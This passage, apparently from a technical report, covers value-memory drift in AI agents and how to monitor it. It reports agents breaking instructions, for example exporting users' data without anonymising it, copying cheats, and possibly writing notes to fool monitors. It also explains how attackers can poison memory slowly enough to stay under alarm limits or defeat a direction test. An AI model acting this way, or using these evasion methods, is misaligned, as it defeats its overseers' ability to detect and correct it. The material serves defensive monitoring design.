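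There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the other three. The closest experiment, in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), concerns value conflicts within a single session. Three models were given 12 coding tasks in a row, with an instruction that favoured one value over another. The pairs were utility and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. In some runs, comments in the code argued for breaking the instruction.

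The models mostly drifted towards security and privacy. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to favour efficiency but comments argued for security, it almost never violated the instruction at first, but did so in every run by the ninth task. Comments arguing for efficiency had little effect on it when the instruction favoured security. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception. Comments about usefulness led it to export users' data without removing their identities, despite an instruction to anonymise everything.

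Saebo and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise. But the comments were meant to pressure the agents, and the agents stored nothing between sessions. The experiment shows that models don't hold all values equally firmly, so an agent reflecting on a conflict would likely favour the values from its training. That could be good for users, but the agent could still be disobeying a legitimate instruction.

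### What MemEvoBench measured

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines misleading memories, stored answers and biased feedback in one benchmark. Its 108 question cases cover 36 types of risk in seven areas, including health, finance and privacy. In another 83 workflow cases, the agent uses tools in 20 simulated environments, such as email and online shopping. Every case has three rounds of related requests, and the software adds the agent's response to memory after each round. In runs with biased feedback, a simulated user praises risky shortcuts and criticises safe answers that take more time or effort.

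No attacker intervenes during the rounds, but most of the design is adversarial. The researchers seeded the memory with misleading entries, many of them mostly accurate but missing a warning. They also made the questions more persuasive, for example by adding time pressure, and the simulated user consistently favours risk. The design resembles ordinary drift only in that it stores the agent's own responses. The high failure rates are therefore weak evidence about normal use, but comparisons between conditions are still informative.

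The next table shows attack success rates averaged across all nine models. An attack counts as successful if the response encourages the risky behaviour or merely fails to warn about it.

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
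| Workflows, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

The control without memory suggests that the rise on workflows without feedback is not drift. Xie and colleagues ran that control on three models for questions and two for workflows. The table gives the results without feedback for rounds 1, 2 and 3.

| Model and task | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, questions | 50.5%, 71.7%, 66.7% | 85.2%, 91.7%, 89.8% |
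| Qwen3-Next-80B, questions | 42.6%, 61.1%, 64.8% | 84.2%, 80.5%, 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 27.3%, 32.3%, 21.2% | 67.0%, 55.0%, 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, workflows | 78.3%, 83.1%, 89.2% | 77.1%, 86.9%, 89.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, workflows | 77.1%, 84.3%, 88.0% | 78.3%, 80.7%, 84.3% |

On workflows, the rates rose about as much without memory, so the later tasks were probably harder. On questions, memory did a lot of harm, but the gap between runs with and without it was widest in round 1, before any of the agent's own answers had entered the memory. The planted entries must have caused that gap, and there is no sign in the control that stored answers widened it.

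The effect of feedback is clearer because the comparison uses the same requests in the same round. By round 3, after only two rounds of ratings, biased feedback had substantially raised the average attack success rate, by 10 percentage points on questions and 6 on workflows.

Xie and colleagues also tested two defences. The safety prompt told the model to examine its memories critically and reject unsafe advice. The correction tool let the model rewrite a misleading entry before answering. These are the nine-model averages for round 3:

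| Condition | No defence | Safety prompt | Correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 75.2% | 54.5% | 35.4% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 85.5% | 69.6% | 49.9% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 84.3% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 90.1% | 87.0% | 81.9% |

The contrast is largest for Qwen3-235B. Without feedback, the correction tool cut its third-round rate from 76.9% to 16.7% on questions, but only from 83.1% to 70.0% on workflows. Part of the difference may come from web search, which the agents had alongside the tool on questions but not on workflows. A false medical claim is also easier to look up than a bad habit in a work routine. The workflow result is probably the better guide for a value memory, since an agent can't look up online whether its record of its own conduct is right.

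The correction tool can even do harm. When Xie and colleagues repeated the workflow test with the memory system A-MEM, the tool raised Qwen3-32B's third-round rate from 72.3% to 84.3%. Most models also became worse, from one round to the next, at identifying misleading entries. An agent that edits its own value memory needs an outside check, because the memory it is correcting may already have affected its judgement.

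### Whether drift tends towards misalignment

The experiments show that memory can change conduct, but researchers disagree about whether such changes tend towards misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with the developers' intentions. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd compares agents that reinterpret their values in the light of new beliefs with people who do the same. A child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian, and one who learns that lying works may start to lie. Herd expects reflection to make an agent's beliefs and values more coherent, which he calls value crystallization, but he considers the outcome hard to predict and possibly good. His later post, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, proposes studying how current models reason about their goals.

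Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives a reason to expect drift in a harmful direction. Suppose many copies of an agent share a memory, and a few of them come to want lasting influence. Only those copies have a motive to write notes that pass their values on, so a rare disposition could become common through the shared memory. Testing before release might miss this because months of accumulated notes are difficult to simulate.

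When the post appeared in 2025, Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. Vaid has since shown that cheating can spread between agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But those agents were copying a working solution, and there was no sign that anyone was trying to spread a value. On the next problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. The experiment supports the idea that bad conduct can spread, but not that influence-seeking values spread best.

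*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) makes a more general argument by comparing alignment to heat in a pot. A warm pot in a cold room is a specific arrangement that random motion gradually destroys. An aligned system is also in a specific state, so random changes to its memory or parameters might gradually make it misaligned. Developers can correct the changes they detect, but if their tests stay fixed, the changes those tests can't detect would accumulate.

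Clymer and colleagues then raise a strong objection to this argument. A system that is misaligned but passes every test is also in a very specific state, so random change should not favour it unless there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. Even then, the system would have to change from aligned to secretly misaligned without a detectable failure on the way. Nobody has shown that either condition holds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose developers did not train it to be harmless or honest, seemed mostly benign in its written reasoning.

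Clymer and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 agents gives another reason to doubt the hypothesis. In it, developers replace agents that become detectably misaligned with aligned ones whose traits come from the surviving population. Agents that drift quickly tend to disappear, so the average rate of drift falls over time. How much undetectable misalignment builds up before it falls depends on how many agents were stable at the start. The researchers guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice, but they want more experiments.

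The argument from entropy explains why a value memory would lose detail better than it explains why the memory would gain new aims. Repeated summaries turn a precise rule into a vague one, which gives less protection. But in the experiments where conduct moved in a definite direction, there was a specific pressure behind it, such as a biased rating, a cheat that was accepted or a value from training. A designer will learn more by looking for these pressures than by assuming that every change leads to misalignment.

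Memory stored as text also has a safety benefit, because people can read it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a monitor can examine what the agent has retained as well as what it does, and an operator can remove the memory if the agent's behaviour changes too much. A commenter on the post adds that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, and may be harder to fake. These advantages shrink if the memory is a set of numbers that nobody can interpret, or if the agent learns to write notes to satisfy the monitor.

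### Measuring drift in a particular agent

An operator can measure drift without an attacker by running three copies of the agent on the same ordinary tasks, with no outsider able to write to their memories. One copy has no memory, one reads the original memory but cannot change it, and one updates its memory as usual. At intervals, the operator gives all three a fixed set of test tasks in random order, with storage switched off so that the tests do not alter the memory. If the copy with the updating memory starts to behave differently from the one with the frozen memory, the updates caused the difference. A change that appears in all three must have another cause, such as harder tasks or a new version of the model.

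Each run has to be long enough for feedback to take effect. With feedback, the memory approaches its resting point with a half-life of about 0.69/((1 − β)(1 − ρ)) turns. At β = 0.99, that is about 69 turns if ρ is 0 but about 690 if ρ is 0.9, so a 200-turn trial could miss most of the drift. Several runs are better than one because a memory with strong feedback can also wander at random.

For a text memory, the operator should list every rule and exception in the original and check which ones remain after the first, third and tenth summaries. The operator should also repeat the trial with and without user ratings. In *MemEvoBench*, that comparison separated the effect of feedback from the difficulty of the tasks. It would also show whether ratings from an agent's own users are pushing it towards shortcuts.

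## Choosing between a fixed anchor and a moving baseline

Once operators know how fast the memory changes on its own, they have to decide whether to compare the agent's behavior with a fixed anchor, a moving baseline, or a combination of the two.

### The case for a moving baseline

An agent's behavior often changes for legitimate reasons. An assistant that wrote friendly newsletters may start chasing unpaid invoices, which calls for more firmness. A developer may fix a fault that made it too cautious, or a new user may prefer blunt answers. After such a change, an alarm based on a fixed anchor fires on almost every turn until someone moves the anchor, and people soon start ignoring it. A moving baseline adjusts to these changes automatically.

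Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, compared fixed limits with limits based on moving averages in simulated teams of agents. Fixed limits took 12.3 seconds to detect that agents had strayed from their task and had a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Moving-average limits took 9.8 seconds and had a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. Adding a test for unusual combinations of scores reduced these figures to 5.6 seconds and 0.9%, so the moving averages account for less than half of the total improvement. The simulation did not include an attacker trying to stay within the limits.

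Developers face a similar choice when they train models by reinforcement learning. A penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) replaced the fixed copy with an exponential moving average of the model's parameters, which raised a small model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the penalty for leaving a fixed reference can grow until the model hardly learns, so its developers periodically replace the reference with a recent snapshot. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets work better than weakening the penalty over time.

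These results show that an old reference can hold back improvement. But a model learning mathematics also gets a reward for each correct answer, so its developers can check whether it is moving in a good direction. A value memory has no such check if its only standard is the moving average.

### The case for a fixed anchor

The agent cannot move a fixed anchor, so in the earlier silent-alarm example, an alarm that measured change from a fixed anchor detected the slow decline.

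*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) proves that a better alarm cannot fully make up for a moving baseline. Suppose an operator wants to tolerate honest changes of up to 0.001 per turn in either direction. An attacker who lowers the scores by 0.001 per turn produces the same record as an honest decline, so no test of the scores can tell them apart. If honest conduct is improving by 0.001 per turn, the attacker can push the scores down by 0.002 per turn and the record will still show a permitted decline. Attacks can therefore go undetected at up to twice the tolerated rate, however far the scores eventually move.

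Atarmla also simulated a monitor that keeps adjusting its threshold so that 10% of inputs trigger an alarm. A sudden change of four standard deviations temporarily raised the alarm rate to 26%, but a gradual change twice as large never raised it above 14%.

A fixed anchor avoids this problem only if the operator treats every lasting change as abnormal. If some changes are legitimate, the anchor will block them or raise false alarms. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* calls the result "knowledge ossification" and gives the example of a memory that rejects a user's new address because it contradicts the old one. Distinguishing drift from a legitimate update remains an open problem.

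An anchor can also be wrong from the start. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a program that warns a coding agent when a user's request resembles known mistakes more than good practice. The first anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness". They separated good requests from bad ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rewriting them as concrete actions raised the score to 0.79. The maxims were sensible, and only testing showed that they were useless for this kind of comparison.

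A stored score of 0.8 keeps its meaning only if the scorer stays the same. If the provider updates the scoring model, the same conduct may receive 0.7. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) solves this by keeping a fixed set of examples with human scores and regularly rescoring them with the current model. Changes in the agent cannot affect these examples, so a shift in their scores must come from the scorer. This method correctly identified a silent change of scoring model in all 60 test runs. A designer should therefore store some scored conversations along with the anchor's numbers.

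### How attackers exploited updating in face recognition

Phones and laptops that recognise faces store a template, a set of measurements that a neural network computes from pictures of the owner. Faces age, and people grow beards or start wearing glasses, so a fixed template might eventually lock the owner out. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes how products deal with this. Apple's Face ID adds a new picture to the template after a successful login if its quality is good enough. It can also add a picture that failed to match if the owner enters the passcode soon afterwards. Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before it updates the template.

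In this attack, someone with one photograph of the owner and access to the camera wears glasses with a coloured pattern. A program designs the pattern to shift the network's measurements of the attacker's face towards the owner's. When the system accepts a picture of the attacker, it adds that picture to the template, which extends the accepted region towards the attacker's real face. Each new pair of glasses can then disguise the attacker a little less, until the system accepts the attacker without glasses.

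Lovisotto and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, adding the glasses to photographs by computer. Each template began with ten pictures, and an attack succeeded if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised photographs. When the attacker knew the system, over 70% of attacks succeeded within ten injected pictures for every network and matching method. The table gives the results for one network, FaceNet.

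| What the system compares a new picture with | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all stored pictures | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| An average that favours recent pictures | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| The nearest stored picture | 40% | 93% | 95% |

An average that gives more weight to recent pictures is the closest match to a value memory. After three injections, it was about six times as vulnerable as the plain average.

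The success rate fell to around 15% when the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network. Most of these attacks failed because the system never accepted a disguised picture. This gives the designer of a value memory little reassurance, because conduct slightly worse than the remembered average already passes, so an attacker does not have to imitate anyone.

The owners would have noticed little, because the system rejected them barely more often than before. Kloft and Laskov's cap on false alarms would therefore have helped little here.

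### Whether a direction test suits value scores

Lovisotto and colleagues propose a defence that looks for updates that keep pointing in the same direction. For each new picture, the software computes the direction from the centre of the template to that picture, then the cosine of the angle between this direction and the previous one. The cosine tends to be higher during an attack, because the attacker has to keep moving towards one particular face, while legitimate pictures scatter more.

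The test's limit was the equal error rate, where the share of attack updates it missed equaled the share of honest updates it wrongly flagged. That rate was about 7% for most kinds of honest variation and 14% for glasses on two of the three networks, and somewhat lower on the third. With the test in place, the system caught over 99% of attacks by the second injected picture, when it still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photographs.

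Glasses caused the most errors because they shift the measurements in a consistent direction. Honest improvement in an agent also shifts its scores consistently. If a coaching note asks for more candour and the agent responds, its scores will keep falling on the same side of the value stored in memory. The face experiment gives little idea of how often this would cause false alarms, because Lovisotto and colleagues shuffled the honest pictures, so the test never included a face that aged steadily. Even a 7% error rate would mean about seven false alarms a day for an agent with 100 turns a day.

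Value scores also have far fewer dimensions than face embeddings. FaceNet describes a face with 512 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular. With four values, two random directions lie within 60 degrees of each other about 20% of the time. With one value, two random changes go in the same direction half the time, so a match means very little.

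An attacker who knows about the test can also get around it by pushing the memory 45 degrees to the left of the target on one turn and 45 degrees to the right on the next. Consecutive updates would then be at right angles, with a cosine of 0, and the attack would take only about 41% longer. Honest turns between the attacker's turns would also hide the pattern, unless the software compared updates from the same user or document.

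Value scores have one advantage over faces: one end of the scale is usually better, so an operator can ignore steady improvement and investigate only steady decline. This direction test works for a value such as honesty, but not for caution, which can become excessive, as it did in the security policy that learned to block legitimate invitations. The test would also miss a scorer that had become too generous. It is therefore better for choosing conversations for a person to read than for rejecting updates automatically.

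### Capping the distance from an anchor

One way to combine the two references is to let the memory move freely within a set distance R of a fixed anchor. If an update would move the memory beyond that distance, the software rejects the update or raises an alarm.

In the earlier example, an attacker turned a memory from candour to kindness, moving it 90 degrees in 34 turns without triggering an alarm that checks each turn. A second alarm that measures the memory's drift from its starting direction, with the same limit of 0.1 (25.8 degrees), would fire on turn 10. At β = 0.99, the attack would take 335 turns, and the second alarm would fire at about turn 100.

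By turn 10 at β = 0.9, the agent's conduct is 49 degrees from the original direction, and its candour has fallen from 1 to about 0.65. Conduct moves further than the memory does, so a cap on the memory still lets conduct move by the cap plus the limit for a single turn. If the software only rejects updates at the cap and raises no alarm, the attacker can keep conduct almost 52 degrees from the original direction indefinitely.

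The cap stops any attack that has to move the memory further than R from the anchor. Unlike the limits based on the attacker's share or the feedback strength, it does not depend on assumptions about how honest turns behave. However, it allows any change within R, however fast. If honest turns have already moved the memory to one edge of this range, an attacker can move it to the opposite edge, a total change of 2R.

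If the agent does not closely follow its memory, a cap on the memory can be much tighter than a limit on single turns, because the memory is an average and varies much less than individual scores. The designer should cap each value separately, since a combined cap of 0.25 across all values would let the financial assistant lose transparency completely.

The cap's main drawback is that it blocks large legitimate changes. Lovisotto and colleagues make this objection to a similar defence by Biggio and colleagues, which discards a run of updates that quickly moves a face template outside a set region. Pictures of one user with a moustache formed a separate cluster, so the defence could have prevented the template from adapting to his moustache. Similarly, a new job could call for changes to an agent's memory that the cap would block.

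An experiment on a language model offers some evidence that such limits need not make a system less capable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character. Whenever activity along that direction falls below a set level, the software raises it to that level. The researchers tested four levels based on the model's normal range and chose the one that best balanced safety and ability. On prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, this limit cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

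That experiment included no legitimate long-term change for the cap to block, so it does not measure the cap's main drawback. Capping also requires access to the model's internals. The researchers found that models mostly kept their usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The models' position depended more on the user's latest message than on their previous position. A change in what users talk about can therefore look like a change in the agent, which would cause false alarms when monitoring a value memory.

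The anchor can also influence the agent before the memory reaches the cap. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes showing an agent examples of its early conduct, with more examples as drift grows. This reduced drift by 70% in a simulation, though the result depends on how the simulated agents respond to examples. Showing the agent its anchor should also lower the feedback strength. However, Rath uses an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline, which would include any mistakes or poisoned entries, so someone should review the examples first.

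### Comparing a fast average with a slow one

A second design replaces the anchor with two averages of the same scores, for example with β = 0.99 and β = 0.999, and raises an alarm when they differ by more than 0.1.

Suppose the conduct score suddenly falls by 0.3 and stays there. The fast average follows within a few hundred turns while the slow one lags, so the alarm fires at about turn 48. It stops at about turn 1,100, when the slow average has nearly caught up. This suits an operator who wants a warning about each lasting change but does not want to reset anything by hand. If nobody responds before the alarm stops, the lower standard becomes the new baseline.

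A gradual decline may never trigger the alarm. When scores change by a steady amount c per turn, each average lags by cβ/(1 − β), so the gap between the two averages settles at 900c. A decline of 0.0001 per turn produces a gap of 0.09, just below the limit, but would take the memory from 0.8 to 0 in about 8,000 turns, or 80 days at 100 turns a day. With a third, even slower average, an attacker would have to lower the scores more slowly, but a slow enough decline would still avoid the alarm.

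The design requires only one more stored number for each value. Its false alarms come from sudden legitimate changes and from random variation in the fast average. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends adaptive thresholds for sudden drift, paired with a validated fixed reference. The fixed reference would detect the slow decline that the two averages miss.

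### Moving the anchor only with approval

In the third design, the anchor changes only when an authorised person approves the change. The PIN in Windows Hello similarly gives the system evidence that does not come from the face. For an agent, that evidence might be a new job description or a user's written request. Atarmla's proof covers tests that use only the scores, so a reviewer with this evidence can distinguish changes that such tests cannot.

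Automatic resets, such as those in *Scaling Up RL*, do not offer the same protection. If the cap is 0.2 and the software moves the anchor to the current memory every month, an attacker can move the memory another 0.2 each month.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes regularly correcting the memory against a permanent log of the raw interactions. If each summary update adds an error of at most ε and the software corrects the memory every N updates, the accumulated error stays near Nε instead of growing indefinitely. This is a good remedy for errors introduced by summaries, although nobody has tested it. But if the agent's conduct itself gets worse, the log will record that accurately, and a memory rebuilt from the log will have the same lower standard. The log can help a reviewer investigate a change but cannot replace an approved anchor.

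Wang's *Nautilus Compass* includes a working procedure for changing anchors. Users mark each alert as right or wrong, and the program proposes new anchors and weights from these marks. It accepts a proposal only if it improves the score on a fixed test by more than 0.005, and it records changes in a log designed to reveal tampering. A designer could use the same steps for a value memory, but the users' marks would be another write channel. Each "wrong" mark multiplies a warning's weight by 0.7, so five of them cut it to about 17% of its original value. The fixed test would prevent this only if it included the kind of case the warning covers.

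Human approval stops an attacker from moving the anchor through the agent's conduct alone. Changes within the cap can still do damage between reviews, and a reviewer can make mistakes or approve a series of small changes that add up to a large one. Five approved reductions of 0.15 lower a standard by 0.75. The reviewer should therefore see the original anchor and every later version.

Requiring approval takes staff time and causes delay. Combining it with a cap keeps this manageable, because someone has to decide only when the memory reaches the cap or a planned change is due. A small team that cannot review these cases promptly may do better to anchor fewer values than to anchor many and ignore the alarms.

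### Deciding which values to anchor

A designer can anchor some values and let others move. An anchor best suits values whose legitimate changes always come from a decision, such as a new rule about payments. The operator can update the anchor when they make that decision, which adds little work. A user's taste in jokes, by contrast, shows up in ordinary conversations, and asking for approval each time it changes would defeat the purpose of learning it.

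The choice also depends on who would be harmed if the standard got worse. Users may choose how an assistant speaks to them, but they should not be able to make it less honest with other people. Changes in tone are obvious and easy to reverse, whereas a dropped payment check may go unnoticed until money is missing. Values that rarely come up also belong in the anchor, because an average contains little evidence about them and repeated summaries tend to lose them.

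For an assistant that handles correspondence and pays invoices, these criteria might give the following arrangement.

| What the agent should do | Reference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a changed account number by phone | Fixed anchor | The rule rarely applies, and losing it could be expensive |
| Be honest with suppliers | Fixed minimum, with no upper limit | Decline harms other people, while improvement needs no approval |
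| Be cautious about unusual requests | Moving baseline with a cap in both directions | Too little caution causes losses, and too much blocks legitimate work |
| Match the user's preferred tone and length | Moving baseline | The user can notice and correct a mistake |

Some values need to be split before a designer can choose between a fixed anchor and a moving baseline. "Candour", for example, can mean both telling the truth and speaking bluntly. A user may want gentler wording after a bereavement, and a moving baseline can adjust to that preference. But if the same score also measures truthfulness, the agent's standard for telling the truth may fall as its wording becomes gentler. The designer should score the two separately and anchor only truthfulness.

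## Setting an alarm that can see slow drift

Once a designer has chosen a reference, the operator still needs a rule for when a deviation from it matters. A cumulative alarm adds up small deviations over many turns and fires when the sum exceeds a limit, whereas a threshold alarm checks each turn separately.

### The speed limit of a threshold alarm

Suppose a score falls by s on every turn, and the alarm compares each new score with the memory as it stood before the turn. Call the distance between them g. Each update closes a share 1 − β of the gap, and the next score widens it by s:

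gₜ₊₁ = βgₜ + s

The first gap is s. At β = 0.9, the next three are 1.9s, 2.71s and 3.44s, and they level off at 10s. For any β, the gap approaches but never exceeds

g = s/(1 − β)

A threshold alarm with limit T never fires if the score falls by T(1 − β) or less per turn. With T = 0.3, a score can fall from +0.9 to −0.9, almost the whole scale, without triggering the alarm.

| β | Fastest decline that never triggers the alarm | Turns to fall from +0.9 to −0.9 | Time at 100 turns a day |
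|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 per turn | 60 | Less than a day |
| 0.99 | 0.003 per turn | 600 | 6 days |
| 0.999 | 0.0003 per turn | 6,000 | 60 days |

An attacker who starts with a sudden drop of 0.3 can finish slightly sooner, in about 50 turns at β = 0.9. After that first drop, the speed limit is the same, and it matches the speed Kloft and Laskov calculated for an attacker who controls every input.

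Lowering T lowers the speed limit in proportion but causes more false alarms. If the scores normally vary with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.1, setting T to 0.3 gives the three-sigma limit common in factories. According to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010), that limit produces false alarms on 0.27% of observations, or about one in 370. Setting T to 0.2 would produce one about every 22 turns.

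Random variation also makes the speed limit less exact, because a low score can trigger the alarm when the gap is already wide. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP, lists the average number of observations before an alarm for gaps of different sizes. At β = 0.99, a decline of 0.003 per turn opens a gap of three standard deviations, which triggers the alarm every second turn on average. A careful attacker would go more slowly. At 0.0005 per turn, the gap is 0.05 and the alarm fires on average once in 155 turns. The fall from +0.9 to −0.9 then takes 3,600 turns and sets off about 23 alarms, compared with ten from chance alone. An operator might notice the increase by counting alarms, but would find only a single low score when investigating each one separately.

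### How a cumulative alarm works

The usual cumulative alarm is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. To detect a decline, the software keeps one running number for each value:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (a − xₜ) − k)

Here a is the reference, xₜ is the new score, and S starts at zero. The test subtracts a small slack, k, from the shortfall on every turn so that ordinary variation does not add up. The alarm fires when S exceeds the limit h. Because S cannot go below zero, a long period of good conduct does not hide a later decline. A second sum with the signs reversed detects increases.

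The following example uses a fixed anchor of 0.80, a slack of 0.05 and a limit of 0.50. The agent's conduct gets worse after the third turn.

| Turn | Score | Shortfall from 0.80 | Shortfall minus slack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.86 | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
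| 6 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

The cumulative alarm fires on turn 10. A threshold alarm with a limit of 0.3 never fires, because no score is more than 0.20 below the anchor. The cumulative sum was last at zero on turn 3, so the decline probably began on turn 4, and a copy of the memory saved before then is likely to be clean.

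The test depends on the direction of each deviation, so it should use the score for each value. SAFi's cosine drift is unsuitable because it is never negative and does not distinguish a decline from an improvement.

### Delay and false alarms compared

JMP's table compares a 3σ threshold with a CUSUM that has a slack of 0.5σ and a limit of 5σ. Both tests check for changes in either direction from a fixed target.

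| Lasting change in the average | Threshold: average observations before an alarm | CUSUM: average observations before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4σ | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a change of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the threshold, with fewer false alarms. The threshold is faster only for changes above about 2.5σ, and by less than one observation. In a value memory, a serious violation could happen in that one turn, so it makes sense to run both. Their false alarms add up, in the worst case to about one every 206 turns, so the operator should set each limit a little higher than if it were used alone.

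*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a similar difference outside simulations, in maintenance records for an escalator whose repair times and times between faults gradually became shorter. An adaptive CUSUM crossed its alarm limit by the 16th observation, even with a limit that allows only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The threshold chart never raised an alarm, even with a limit that allows one false alarm every 50 observations.

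Statisticians have proposed many refinements, such as an extra alarm when two of the last three points are unusually high. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) recalculated the published comparisons for several CUSUM charts with such extra rules and found no convincing reason to abandon the standard version with a slack of 0.5σ, so a designer can start with that version.

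### Why the reference still matters

On a moving baseline, a cumulative alarm lowers the speed limit but does not remove it. Each update moves the memory by 1 − β times the new deviation, so the deviations over any period add up to the memory's total movement divided by 1 − β. The slack is then subtracted on every turn. The alarm fires only if, over some stretch of m turns, the memory falls by more than

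(1 − β)(h + km)

Over a long period, the term with m dominates, so a decline of k(1 − β) per turn or less never triggers the alarm. With k = 0.05, this maximum undetected rate is one sixth of the rate for a threshold of 0.3. An undetected fall from +0.9 to −0.9 therefore takes at least about 360 turns at β = 0.9 and 3,600 at β = 0.99.

With a fixed anchor, the alarm can detect even a very slow decline, because the shortfall keeps growing for as long as the decline continues. The next table gives the turn on which each alarm fires during a steady decline with no random variation. It uses β = 0.99, a threshold of 0.3, a slack of 0.05 and a cumulative limit of 0.5.

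| Decline per turn | Threshold, moving baseline | Cumulative, moving baseline | Threshold, fixed anchor | Cumulative, fixed anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Never | 39 | 101 | 35 |
| 0.001 | Never | 117 | 301 | 82 |
| 0.0003 | Never | Never | 1,001 | 224 |

With the slowest decline, the cumulative alarm on a fixed anchor fires when the score has fallen by only 0.07. An attacker can still keep the score less than 0.05 below the anchor, but staying in that range limits how far conduct can fall, however long the attacker waits. Even then, random variation eventually triggers an alarm. In JMP's table, a lasting change of 0.25σ, half the slack, triggers one after 139 observations on average.

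Setting the slack to zero would also remove the speed limit on a moving baseline. But the sum would then measure how far the memory had fallen from its highest point so far, which amounts to adding a fixed reference.

### Slow poisoning of a network detector

In the best-known experiment on slow poisoning, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a program that detects denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which traffic varies most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much traffic lies outside them. An attacker can send irregular junk traffic along the route of a planned attack, so that the detector comes to treat large swings on that route as normal.

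They tested this on traffic from Abilene, a research network in the United States, with 144 flows between its 12 hubs. With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. When the attacker added enough junk traffic during one week of training to raise average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of attacks if the attacker could see only the traffic on one link, and 38% if the attacker could see the whole network.

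An attacker who spread the junk over several weeks could succeed with smaller increases, even though the detector retrained every week and discarded any data it had flagged. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the attacks after three weeks. An attacker who poisoned only one week needed an immediate increase of about 18% for the same result. With growth of 15% a week, the detector missed over 70% of the attacks after three weeks. It rejected much of the junk at first, but after a month its model of normal traffic had shifted so far that it rejected only about 5%, as it did on the slower schedules.

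The replacement detector, also called Antidote, measures variation in a way that a minority of extreme observations cannot dominate. It sets its alarm limit from the median (the middle value in a sorted list) and the typical distance of observations from the median. After one week of poisoning, it missed about half as many attacks as the original detector. In the multi-week test with 2% weekly growth, it still missed fewer than 20% after ten weeks, while the original missed more than half. When the junk grew faster, Antidote rejected more and more of it, and its miss rate eventually fell. On the slowest schedules, the miss rate kept rising gradually, so adding junk slowly still helped the attacker.

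The multi-week results come from simulated traffic, because the real traffic changed so much between weeks that the original detector often performed badly without any attack. Using simulated traffic makes the results a fair test of the poisoning, but they don't show how well Antidote handles ordinary changes in traffic.

The same idea could protect a value memory against an outsider who controls a small share of the turns. If 5% of scores are −1 and the rest vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average settles at 0.71 but the median stays at about 0.79. This protection depends on the honest majority of scores staying where it was. If the agent follows its own memory, or falls slightly short of it on most turns, the honest scores decline and so does the median. A median is therefore a good supplement to a fixed anchor but a poor replacement for one.

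### Detectors for industrial plants

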